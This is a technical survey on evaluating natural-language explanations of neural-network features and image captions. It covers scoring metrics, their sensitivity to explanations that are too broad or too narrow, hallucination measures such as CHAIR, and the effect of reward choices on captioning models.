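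Many human studies of neuron explanations measured recall without calling it that. The researchers showed people the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fit them. This avoids the work of labeling the inactive images, most of which are unrelated to the description. As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a measure sensitive to both overly broad and overly narrow descriptions.

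In practice, mistaken explanations are often too broad or too narrow. "Birds" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and "black cats" is too narrow for one that responds to all cats. An explanation is also too narrow if it names only one of a neuron's several unrelated meanings.

### Halving and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any scoring formula. Both start from a unit whose correct label is known and a list $c$ of $n$ entries, one per input, which are 1 where the label fits and 0 where it does not. Suppose $m$ of the entries are 1.

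1. Compute the score of the correct list $c$ against the unit's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For the Missing Labels test, change each 1 in the list to 0 with probability 1/2. The result stands for an explanation that is too narrow.
3. For the Extra Labels test, keep every 1 and change each 0 to 1 with probability $m/(n-m)$, which doubles the number of 1s on average. The result stands for an explanation that is too broad.
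4. Compute the score of the altered list, and count a success if it is lower by more than 0.001.
5. Repeat for every unit and report the share of successes.

They ran the tests on eight sets of real units, including output neurons, hidden neurons and trained concept detectors in image models, and output neurons in two GPT-2 models. They also used simulated neurons whose activations match a label perfectly. A formula passes if it succeeds more than 90% of the time on each test, both on average across the eight real sets and at every activation frequency in the simulations. The table gives the averages for the real units. An "inverse" score swaps the roles of the explanation and the activation.

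| Score | What it measures | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | Share of fitting inputs that activate | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | Overlap of fitting and activating inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs where fit and activation agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
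| Balanced accuracy | Mean of accuracy on active and on inactive inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean of accuracy on fitting and on other inputs | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| AUC | Chance that an active input fits better than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a fitting input has the higher activation | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of fit and activation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
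| Correlation, top-and-random | The same, on 25 top and 25 random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same, on 25 top and 25 random inputs | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fails |
| Cosine | Correlation without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| WPMI | Fit on active inputs, less a penalty for breadth | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
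| MAD | Mean activation on fitting inputs minus that on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| AUPRC | Average precision, inputs ranked by fit | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | Average precision, inputs ranked by activation | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

Recall never falls when labels are doubled. When labels are halved, precision falls a little less than half the time, about what chance would give, since removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average. Purity, the score that ranks texts by activation, is inverse AUPRC on a selected sample. Inverse AUPRC misses the pass mark only in simulations where the feature is active on about half of all inputs, which is rare in practice.

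Correlation is the most consistent of the five formulas that pass, scoring at least 97% on all eight sets. F1 and IoU pass on average, but they detected halved labels on only 57% of the output neurons of one scene classifier. Both need a cutoff to separate active from inactive, and no single cutoff suits every neuron. The test on hidden neurons also favoured both formulas, because the right labels are unknown and Oikarinen and colleagues used the class label with the highest IoU instead. Cosine has a flaw that neither test covers. Adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations gives no new information about what it responds to, but it makes cosine favour labels that fit almost everything.

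Combining two formulas that fail the tests can produce one that passes, if the two fail in opposite directions. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests on the simulated neurons, as did F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean of recall and AUC still failed, because both favour broad labels. This suggests a cheaper human study, in which people judge the activating inputs to estimate recall and a generative model supplies new inputs to estimate precision. However, generated inputs introduce a bias towards narrow explanations.

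### Why rarity matters

Most of the failures happen because most features are inactive on nearly all inputs. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 inputs out of a million. The right explanation fits exactly those 1,000. One wrong explanation also fits 1,000 others, and another also fits 9,000 others.

| Score | Fits 1,000 (right) | Fits 2,000 | Fits 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
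| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9955 |

Accuracy barely changes because 990,000 inputs neither activate the feature nor fit even the broadest explanation, and all of them count as correct. Balanced accuracy gives the inactive inputs half the weight, but 9,000 errors among 999,000 inactive inputs is still an error rate below 1%. AUC equals balanced accuracy when every judgement of fit is yes or no. Precision, IoU, F1 and correlation depend little or not at all on the many inputs that neither activate the feature nor fit the explanation. When the feature is rare and recall is 1, the correlation is close to the square root of the precision.

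Balanced accuracy falls only slightly, but with perfect data that is enough to rank the explanations correctly. On the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, doubling the labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.0001 for 99.8% of neurons, but by more than 0.01 for only 3.8%. A judge that misreads one text in fifty would introduce errors larger than most of these differences.

If a detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, and the scorer correctly judges whether each text fits the explanation, the scorer's expected accuracy equals the explanation's balanced accuracy over the whole corpus. An explanation that is ten times too broad would have an expected score of 0.9955.

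Simulation uses correlation, which passes both tests, but the 2023 version computed it on top-activating and random excerpts. Take a sample of 25 activating inputs and 25 random ones for the feature above. The explanation that fits 2,000 inputs wrongly fits one input in 1,000, so the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.999^{25} \approx 0.025$$

In the other 97.5% of samples, this explanation is indistinguishable from the right one. For the explanation that fits 10,000 inputs, the chance that a sample includes a wrongly fitting input is only 20%. One such input in a sample lowers the correlation only from 1 to about 0.96.

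Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues match this calculation. Doubling the labels lowered the top-and-random correlation in 2.7% of trials for a feature active on one input in 1,000, in 22.6% for one in 100, and in 92.8% for one in 10. Real units show a similar pattern. On bird photographs, where every label applied to at least 5% of images, the correlation fell for 93% or more of the units. On the output neurons of the ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, it fell for 45% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well in 2023.

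SAE features are easily sparse enough to cause this problem. If a few dozen of 131,000 features are active at a typical token, the average feature is active at one token in a few thousand. It is active in a larger share of 32-token excerpts, perhaps one in a hundred, but even at that rate a sample of top-activating and random excerpts would usually fail to show that an explanation is twice as broad as the feature.

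Researchers can correct for oversampling by weighting each input by how common its kind is. This removes the bias, as Oikarinen and colleagues note, but it does not make a small sample informative. A researcher would need 10,000 random inputs to expect ten that the doubled explanation wrongly fits.

Random extra labels only approximate a word with a broader meaning, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real broader words. For each of the 1,000 output neurons of the ImageNet classifier, they replaced the class with the smallest category above it in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings by kind. For 400 units that represent broader categories, they used the largest subcategory as the narrow label. The five formulas that had passed with random labels passed again, with no result below 91%, and recall still never detected a label that was too broad.

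Oikarinen and colleagues call the results "essentially identical". The verdicts are the same, but some of the numbers differ. Top-and-random correlation detected the broader category for 47% of neurons with random extra labels and 70% with real categories, while AUC detected it for 17% and 52%. One likely reason is that a real category often more than doubles the number of images. Top-and-random correlation may also have improved because it draws its top inputs from the highest 0.2% of activations. That pool is twice the size of a class, so about half of it comes from outside the class. Those images are probably lookalikes, such as other breeds of dog, which the broader category also fits.

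### Which inputs the scorer sees

The lookalikes suggest that a small test can catch a broad explanation if it includes the right inputs. Suppose a detection test for the pets neuron has five activating pictures, three of dogs and two of cats, and five pictures that do not activate it. The number of correct labels depends on which five those are:

| Explanation | Five landscapes | Three wild animals, two landscapes | Five wild animals |
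|---|---|---|---|
| "pets" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "animals" | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "dogs" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The choice of negatives determines whether the test shows that "animals" is too broad, but not whether it shows that "dogs" is too narrow. That depends on the activating pictures. If all five showed dogs, perhaps because the neuron is most active on dogs, "dogs" would also get 10 of 10.

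Random negatives are still the usual choice. In the SAEBench test, Karvonen and colleagues give GPT-4o mini 14 sequences per feature: ten random ones, two with the highest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation. The score is the share of correct predictions. For the feature in the calculation above, the explanation that is ten times too broad would wrongly fit none of the ten random sequences in about 91% of tests. The test also penalises narrow explanations only lightly, because only four of the sequences are meant to activate the feature and the selection of those four favours strong activations. An explanation that fits the two top sequences and misses the other two would still score 12/14, or 0.86.

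*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of features that capture how training a language model to reason changes its internal computation. GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation from up to ten top-activating excerpts, then scored it using five activating texts and five random ones. Accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.84 when the activating texts also came from the top activations, and between 0.69 and 0.73 when they were sampled uniformly from all texts that activate the feature. The other five texts were random in both cases, so the gap must come from the activating texts. Explanations that are too narrow would produce such a gap, but so would weaker activations with no clear pattern.

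How demanding random negatives are depends on the collection they come from. Hu and colleagues used only reasoning transcripts, mostly about mathematics, science and code. An explanation such as "mathematical text" would therefore fit many of the negatives and score badly, but it might do very well against random web pages. Hu and colleagues warn the explainer in its instructions that "math" or "reasoning" alone is not a useful description.

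A better formula cannot make up for negative examples that are easy to rule out. F1 passed both label tests when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it over whole datasets, where inputs that fit an explanation but don't activate the feature occur at their natural rate. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) used F1 to check explanations of features in models that handle images and text, but computed it on held-out activating examples and random questions about photographs. The explanation "this neuron activates for facing direction relations" scored 0.8. The broader "spatial relations" might well have scored as high, because few random questions are about how objects are placed. With equal numbers of activating and random inputs, an explanation that is ten times too broad for a one-in-1,000 feature has an expected F1 above 0.99.

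### Grading by activation strength

In one stricter design, the scorer predicts how active the feature is. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of machine-written text from SAE features and kept only features whose explanations scored well. For each feature, they sorted the documents by peak activation, divided them into quantile bins, and put the inactive documents in a separate bin. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the explanation from snippets of ten documents from across the bins. The same model then read the explanation and predicted the bins of 50 documents. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bins.

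A narrow explanation should do worse in this test than in an ordinary detection test, because the scorer would put weakly activating documents in the inactive bin. A vague explanation that fits all the activating documents equally well gives the scorer no way to rank them. Spearman correlation failed both label tests, but mostly because there were so many irrelevant inputs that they determined the ranks. Using a sample spread across the bins avoids this problem.

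This design still lacks inactive documents that resemble the active ones. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations tend to have high recall but low precision. Their example is a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the explainer will probably leave out "Hello", and the explanation will still get a perfect score. They checked some features informally by having language models turn each explanation into a regular expression, a search pattern that a computer can match exactly. About half of the explanations had an F1 above 99.5%, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

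Their list of the most influential features for detecting machine-written peer reviews seems to include some of these. One has the explanation "academic review feedback or peer review decisions" and a score of 0.870. Read literally, the explanation fits every document in a collection of peer reviews. But the feature was active in 96,612 machine-written reviews and only 229 human ones. Human reviews were not scarce, since another feature was active in 78,205 of them. Someone auditing the detector would learn from the explanation that the feature responds to peer reviews, but not that it responds almost exclusively to machine-written ones.

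Dugan and colleagues suggest hard negatives and synthetic texts as remedies but did not test either. A hard negative is an input that closely resembles the activating ones but leaves the feature inactive, such as "Goodbye Tom". These should be fairly easy to find for features, because a researcher can search a corpus for similar texts, run them through the network and keep those that leave the feature inactive. For captions, a person may have to confirm that a similar alternative is wrong for the image. If the corpus has no text with "Tom" but without "Hello", someone has to write one.

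If researchers use only inactive texts that fit the explanation as hard negatives, the test cannot distinguish an explanation with a precision of 0.9 from one with a precision of 0.1, because both fail on every negative. A more informative method is to sample texts that fit the explanation, whether active or not, and report the share that activate the feature, which is the explanation's precision. Alternatively, researchers can choose negatives that resemble the activating texts without looking at the explanation, so that all explanations of a feature are tested on the same texts. The resulting scores are useful for comparing explanations but do not estimate accuracy on ordinary text.

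### Favouring specific descriptions at the writing stage

MILAN, the 2022 system for describing neurons in vision models, tackles vagueness before any grading takes place. As *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explains, it chooses the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of image regions that activate the neuron most. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe those regions with $d$. A language model trained on the annotators' descriptions estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. With $\lambda = 0$ this is plain captioning. With $\lambda = 1$ it is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the description is for this neuron than for neurons in general.

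One neuron in the paper responds to patches of grass near animals. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.05, and that across all neurons people use these descriptions with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0005. Plain captioning chooses "animals". The specific description is 100 times rarer across all neurons, which multiplies its score relative to "animals" by $100^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ it wins easily. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the factor is about 2.5, enough to make up for being half as probable. If the captioning model gave it a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.05, "animals" would win at $\lambda = 0.2$.

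MILAN gives its penalty on common words a weight of 0.2 because the full penalty tends to produce disfluent text. The penalty discourages every common word, including words such as "the" that a readable sentence needs. MILAN also considers only 50 candidates, all of which the captioning model assigns high probability, so it cannot choose a specific description outside that list.

The added term raised MILAN's BERTScore above that of plain captioning by 0.01 to 0.08 on the four networks (the largest gain was from 0.27 to 0.35). These gains are weak evidence of better descriptions, because a single fixed label later outscored MILAN on this kind of comparison. MILAN still produced some vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns".

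CIDEr gives rare n-grams more weight on the same principle. An n-gram's weight is minus the logarithm of the share of images whose references contain it. Both methods therefore reward text that people rarely use. CIDEr grades captions against references, so a rare word raises the score only if a reference also contains it, and otherwise lowers it. MILAN uses rarity to choose a description, and the only check on a rare phrase is the captioning model's estimate of how well it fits the images.

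Neither method measures how many inputs a description fits. "Items of the sort one might photograph" is a rare phrase that fits almost any image, while "dog" is a common word that fits few. The WPMI score in the table of 18 comes closer to measuring breadth. It has the same form as MILAN's objective, but replaces $p(d)$ with $\bar{c}$, the average fit over all test inputs:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} \big(\log c_i - \lambda \log \bar{c}\big)$$

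Here $c_i$ is how well input $i$ fits the description. Doubling the number of fitting inputs lowers the score by $\lambda \log 2$ for every activating input, however rare the feature is. WPMI detected doubled labels every time in the simulations. On real units, it detected them almost always in three of the eight sets and never in three others. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to settings such as a small $\lambda$, and advise against using WPMI because good settings are hard to find in practice.

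## False statements in captions and explanations

A caption can mention a bench that is not in the photograph, and an explanation can name a trigger that does not activate the feature. Captioning researchers call such false statements *hallucinations*. A vague but true caption, such as "There is an animal", is not a hallucination. Hallucinations in captions are fairly easy to count if someone has already listed the objects in the image, and the first widely used measure relied on such lists.

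### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has one version for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

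Lower is better. If mentions of objects are the only claims that count, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is one minus claim accuracy.

CHAIR covers the 80 kinds of object that annotators outlined in COCO photographs. A list of synonyms maps other words to these kinds, so "player" counts as a person, and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR counts an object as present if annotators outlined it or a reference caption mentions it. Both sources are needed because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which caption writers also call tables, and because caption writers leave out many outlined objects.

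For one photograph, a captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3, and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1 because it contains an absent object. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which gets 0 on both. The false caption had higher CIDEr (0.87 to 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 to 0.13) scores, while METEOR was slightly higher for the true caption.

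### Higher CIDEr, more false objects

If CIDEr can favour a false caption, a model trained to maximise it may learn to write false captions. Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of each of five captioning models, one trained to reproduce human captions and the other trained by reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr. CIDEr scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Model | CIDEr, trained on human captions | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Captions with an absent object, trained on human captions | Captions with an absent object, trained on CIDEr |
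|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown with detected regions | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Training on CIDEr raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of its captions that mention an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Its METEOR and SPICE scores also rose slightly, so none of the usual metrics reflected the increase in false mentions. The FC model, by contrast, mentioned absent objects slightly less often after the same training. Its high initial rate may have left more room to improve, although LRCN's rate was even higher and did not change.

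Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises absent objects too weakly. In the bench caption, for example, the word "bench" matches nothing in an accurate set of references, but the phrase before it, "while sitting on a", may match several of them. A different training method, in which a model learned to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones, lowered the model's CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3 and its share of captions with an absent object from 10.7% to 8.2%.

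The false objects were often things that usually go with the surrounding words. Dining tables were the most common in almost every model, often after "sitting" or "top", and "sink" often followed "kitchen". Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One caption, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", mentioned a fork that wasn't there. The word model's predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The researchers also compared versions of TopDown with various parts removed. Versions that mentioned more absent objects tended to make errors that the word model would also make, while the better versions' errors were closer to the image model's. A captioning model that gets little information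 from the image apparently relies on what people usually write.

People notice such errors. In a study of 500 images, crowd workers rated captions from five models on a scale from 1 to 5. The average correlation between CIDEr and the ratings was 0.282, and adding $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$ to CIDEr raised it to 0.322. The correlations for METEOR and SPICE rose by similar amounts. The gains are modest, but most captions in the study probably mentioned no absent object, and CHAIR gives all such captions the same score.

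These models are from 2018 or earlier and wrote one short sentence per image. Later models write much longer captions, which leave more room for error. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, tested InstructBLIP, a multimodal model from 2023. It mentioned an absent object in 3.1% of its captions when asked for a short caption, and in 60.9% when asked for a detailed description.

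### One wrong word

CHAIR measures how often a captioning model makes false statements. Researchers can also plant a known error in a true caption and see whether a model or metric detects it. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017) replaced one noun in a human caption with a similar one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". It replaced only words that at least two annotators had used for the image, and only with things not on the image's list of objects. For each image, it kept the false caption to which an existing captioning model gave the highest probability. People could tell true captions from false ones 92.9% of the time. The best model in the study did so 64.1% of the time and recognised only 36% of the false captions.

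However, the test's automatic replacements had left patterns in the text that gave the answer away. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words of the captions alone, and it reached 89.3% accuracy. Adding a list of the objects in the image, with the number of each, raised accuracy to 96.5%, above the human result.

That classifier had learned the patterns from FOIL's training captions. Ordinary caption metrics aren't trained on those captions, so FOIL is still useful for comparing them. A metric is counted as correct when it scores the true caption higher than the false one. Sarto and colleagues list accuracies of 54.6% for ROUGE, 66.2% for BLEU, 85.7% for CIDEr and 87.2% for CLIPScore. RefFLEUR, a model judge that receives both the image and the reference captions, reaches 97.3%.

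A metric can do well on FOIL and still be a bad training target, so CIDEr's 85.7% doesn't conflict with what happened when models trained on it. FOIL keeps the rest of the caption the same, so swapping in a false word can only reduce the matches. A captioning model can add a whole phrase, and the matches it gains may outweigh the one false word.

### From a fixed list to separate claims

CHAIR cannot detect a false object outside its 80 kinds. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model that extracts objects from the candidate and reference captions. It also adds objects that a detector finds in the image to the reference objects. It then turns each object into a vector, pairs the candidate's objects with reference objects to maximize total similarity, and uses the lowest similarity among the pairs as the caption's score. If a caption's objects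 have similarities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.3, and adding more correct objects would not raise it.

The matching is designed to penalize wrong details but not vagueness. If a reference mentions a white shirt, "shirt" gets full credit but "purple shirt" does not. ALOHa also scores uncertain wording leniently. If a caption mentions "a fork or knife", only one of them has to be right, and an object that is only "possibly" there doesn't lower the score.

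Petryk and colleagues measured how often ALOHa and CHAIR pointed to an object that really was false.

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT, captions with errors that experts marked | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| FOIL-style captions with objects beyond COCO's | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Original FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% |

The gains of 13.6 and 30.8 points are large, but ALOHa still pointed to the wrong place in most captions. On HAT, this is partly because the errors include false verbs and relations, which neither measure covers. CHAIR does better on the original FOIL because FOIL's false words come from the COCO object list that CHAIR uses. ALOHa also depends on good reference captions, since a correct object can look false if neither the references nor the detector supplies it.

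Captions can be wrong about more than objects. *FINEMATCH* (2024) asks models to find and correct mismatched phrases about entities, attributes, relations and numbers. For long captions, a more general approach is to split the text into short claims and check each one against the image. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a multimodal model rate each claim from 0 to 1 and uses the average to measure claim accuracy. This method needs no reference captions or object list, so it can check colours and counts as well as objects. But its reliability depends on the checking model. In the paper's training runs, the checker was the original version of the model being trained, so the two probably shared some weaknesses.

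### Fewer errors by saying less

The easiest way to avoid false statements is to make fewer statements. Nguyen and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by training InstructBLIP with two rewards. The first was $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$, the claim accuracy for objects, and the second was the harmonic mean of that accuracy and coverage of the objects in the image.

| Reward | Claim accuracy | Coverage | Captions with an absent object |
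|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Claim accuracy only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Claim accuracy and coverage | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With the first reward, the model left out almost four fifths of the objects. Adding coverage to the reward prevented this and lowered claim accuracy by only half a point. These results come from single training runs, but a 50-point gap in coverage is unlikely to be due to chance.

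Some arithmetic shows why the rewards have such different effects. Suppose a caption mentions $m$ objects, $c$ of them correctly, and the image contains $n$. The model is considering one more object that is present with probability $p$. Adding it raises the expected claim accuracy only if

$$\frac{c+p}{m+1} > \frac{c}{m}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{m}$$

A caption with no errors so far can therefore only lose by adding anything uncertain. The harmonic mean is $F = 2c/(m+n)$, and adding the object raises it if

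$$\frac{2c+2p}{m+n+1} > \frac{2c}{m+n}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{F}{2}$$

If a caption names four of the six objects in an image and makes no errors, $F$ is 0.8, so any other object with a probability above 0.4 of being present is worth adding. The reward therefore favours some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. The trained model does not seem to have guessed much, as 93.2% of the objects it mentioned were present. But the reward covers only objects. For one photograph, the original model described "a pair of zebras" and the trained one "several zebras". At most one description can be right, but both get the same credit for mentioning zebras.

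Tang and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they trained a small multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on separate claims. They measured coverage as the share of questions about an image that a judge model could answer from the caption alone.

| Reward | Coverage, charts | Claim accuracy, charts | Coverage, images of text | Claim accuracy, images of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
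| Claim accuracy only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Coverage only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding claim accuracy alone cut coverage by almost ten points on images of text. Combining the accuracy and coverage rewards improved both measures over the original model, on images of text and on charts. Tang and colleagues conclude that one reward alone cannot make captions both complete and correct, but on charts either reward alone improved both measures.

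How much coverage to give up for accuracy depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed on which mattered more. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to adjust the balance without retraining the captioning model. The model writes 30 versions of each sentence, and the method keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of two scores, one for avoiding false objects and one for coverage. With all the weight on avoiding false objects, LLaVA-1.5 had a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 4.5% and a coverage of 76.0%. With all the weight on coverage, the figures were 24.2% and 85.2%.

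Between these extremes, the method improved on the model's ordinary output. With a quarter of the weight on avoiding false objects, coverage was 81.6% and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was 7.7%, compared with 81.3% and 15.1% for ordinary decoding. The method roughly halved the error rate without reducing coverage, but it had to generate many more sentences.

### What makes an explanation false

An explanation can be false because it names a trigger that does not activate the feature, such as the horses in "dogs and horses". It can also be false because it generalises to a category that the activating examples do not support. (Researchers who study natural language autoencoders call false statements confabulations, and an explanation can also be wrong about a feature's effect on the output.)

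Generalising is safer in a caption than in an explanation of a feature. "There is an animal" is true of a photograph of a dog, even though most kinds of animal are missing from it. But the explanation "animals" implies that the feature responds to animals in general, so each kind of animal that doesn't activate it is evidence against the explanation. The difference between an explanation that is too broad and one that is false is therefore a matter of degree. If half of the inputs that fit an explanation activate the feature, the explanation is too broad but still useful. If almost none do, it is wrong, even if it fits every example that the explainer saw.

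*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 explained as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" The feature actually seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the explanation probably fits all the texts that GPT-5 saw. But it also predicts that the feature will respond to "checks", "signs" and "sends". When He and colleagues had a language model write a sentence from the explanation, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it off, the feature's activation was zero.

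A detection test with random texts might also have caught this error, because verbs of this kind are common in English. But random texts would seldom include a rarer word or topic that an explanation wrongly lists as a trigger. If the explanation for the feature about tight ends in American football were "tight ends and goalkeepers", someone would have to write a sentence about a goalkeeper and run it through the network to catch the error.

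### Testing explanations on newly written text

He and colleagues test whole explanations in this way:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten varied sentences that should strongly activate the feature.
2. The researchers run the sentences through the network and record the feature's highest activation in each.
3. A sentence counts as a success if its activation is more than half the highest value on record for the feature on Neuronpedia.

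Generative accuracy, the share of successes, is close to the explanation's precision, but it is measured on sentences written for the test and with a high activation threshold. The test covered 300 features from each layer. The table gives the results for one layer of each of three models.

| Explanations from | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
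| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 33.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 18.8% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 26.6% |

Most sentences based on the default explanations failed, but this does not mean that most of the explanations were false. A sentence also fails if it activates the feature only weakly, or if its writer misunderstood the explanation. Early in training, SAEExplainer explained one feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences succeeded. The final explanation was about the building, commissioning and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all ten succeeded. The early explanation had the right general subject but missed the part of it that activates the feature.

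SAEExplainer is a language model that learns from such tests. It receives a feature's direction instead of example texts, and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations per feature. Another model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of these texts produces. SAEExplainer is then trained to prefer the best candidate over the next best one that scores at least 15% lower, if there is one. The lower-scoring candidate is therefore usually a hard negative.

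As one would expect from the captioning experiments, this reward does not penalise an explanation for leaving out a trigger, and it barely penalises false triggers because only the best of the four texts counts. An explanation that lists one real trigger and three false ones can get the full reward if a single text includes the real one. The final test is stricter because it counts all ten sentences, but it does not measure omissions either.

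The explanations seem to have become narrower. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the explanations scored lower on a separate measure of how well they described the feature's effect on the output. The researchers suggest that choosing the explanation with the strongest activation narrows its meaning. They did not measure recall, so it is unclear how much recall was lost.

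Some evidence from human annotators is more favourable to the explanations. He et al. gave three annotators an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it. With SAEExplainer's explanations, the annotators picked the right text for 43.7 of 50 features on average, compared with 37.3 for GPT-5's, 31 for Neuronpedia's default and 25 expected from guessing. The explanations evidently still fit many strongly activating texts, though the test did not include texts that activated the feature more weakly.

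### Testing one claim at a time

SAEExplainer's explanation of the "Hates" feature mentions film titles, the word "Hates" and "provocative or humorous themes". The text that He and colleagues report as its success describes a man laughing at a list of absurd film titles, all containing "Hates". It reached an activation of 12.44, more than four times the highest value on record. This is good evidence that the explanation contains a real trigger, but the text satisfies all its conditions at once, so the humour and the film titles may not have contributed to the activation.

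Testing each part of an explanation separately could show which parts are false, as it does for the claims in a long caption. No published evaluation of feature explanations seems to have done this. The method would need some changes because the parts of an explanation can be alternatives or joint conditions, while each claim in a caption is true or false regardless of the others. For example, a caption can be right that a photograph contains a woman and wrong that it contains a bench.

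Alternatives are the easy case. To test "dogs and horses", a researcher writes some texts about dogs without horses and others about horses without dogs. If the horse texts leave the feature inactive, that part is false. Joint conditions require removing one at a time:

| Newly written text | What it would mean if the feature were active |
|---|---|
| "Hates" in a humorous film title | The conditions are sufficient together |
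| "Hates" in the title of a grim film | The humour is unnecessary |
| "hates" in an ordinary sentence | The film title is unnecessary |
| A humorous film title without "Hates" | The word is unnecessary |

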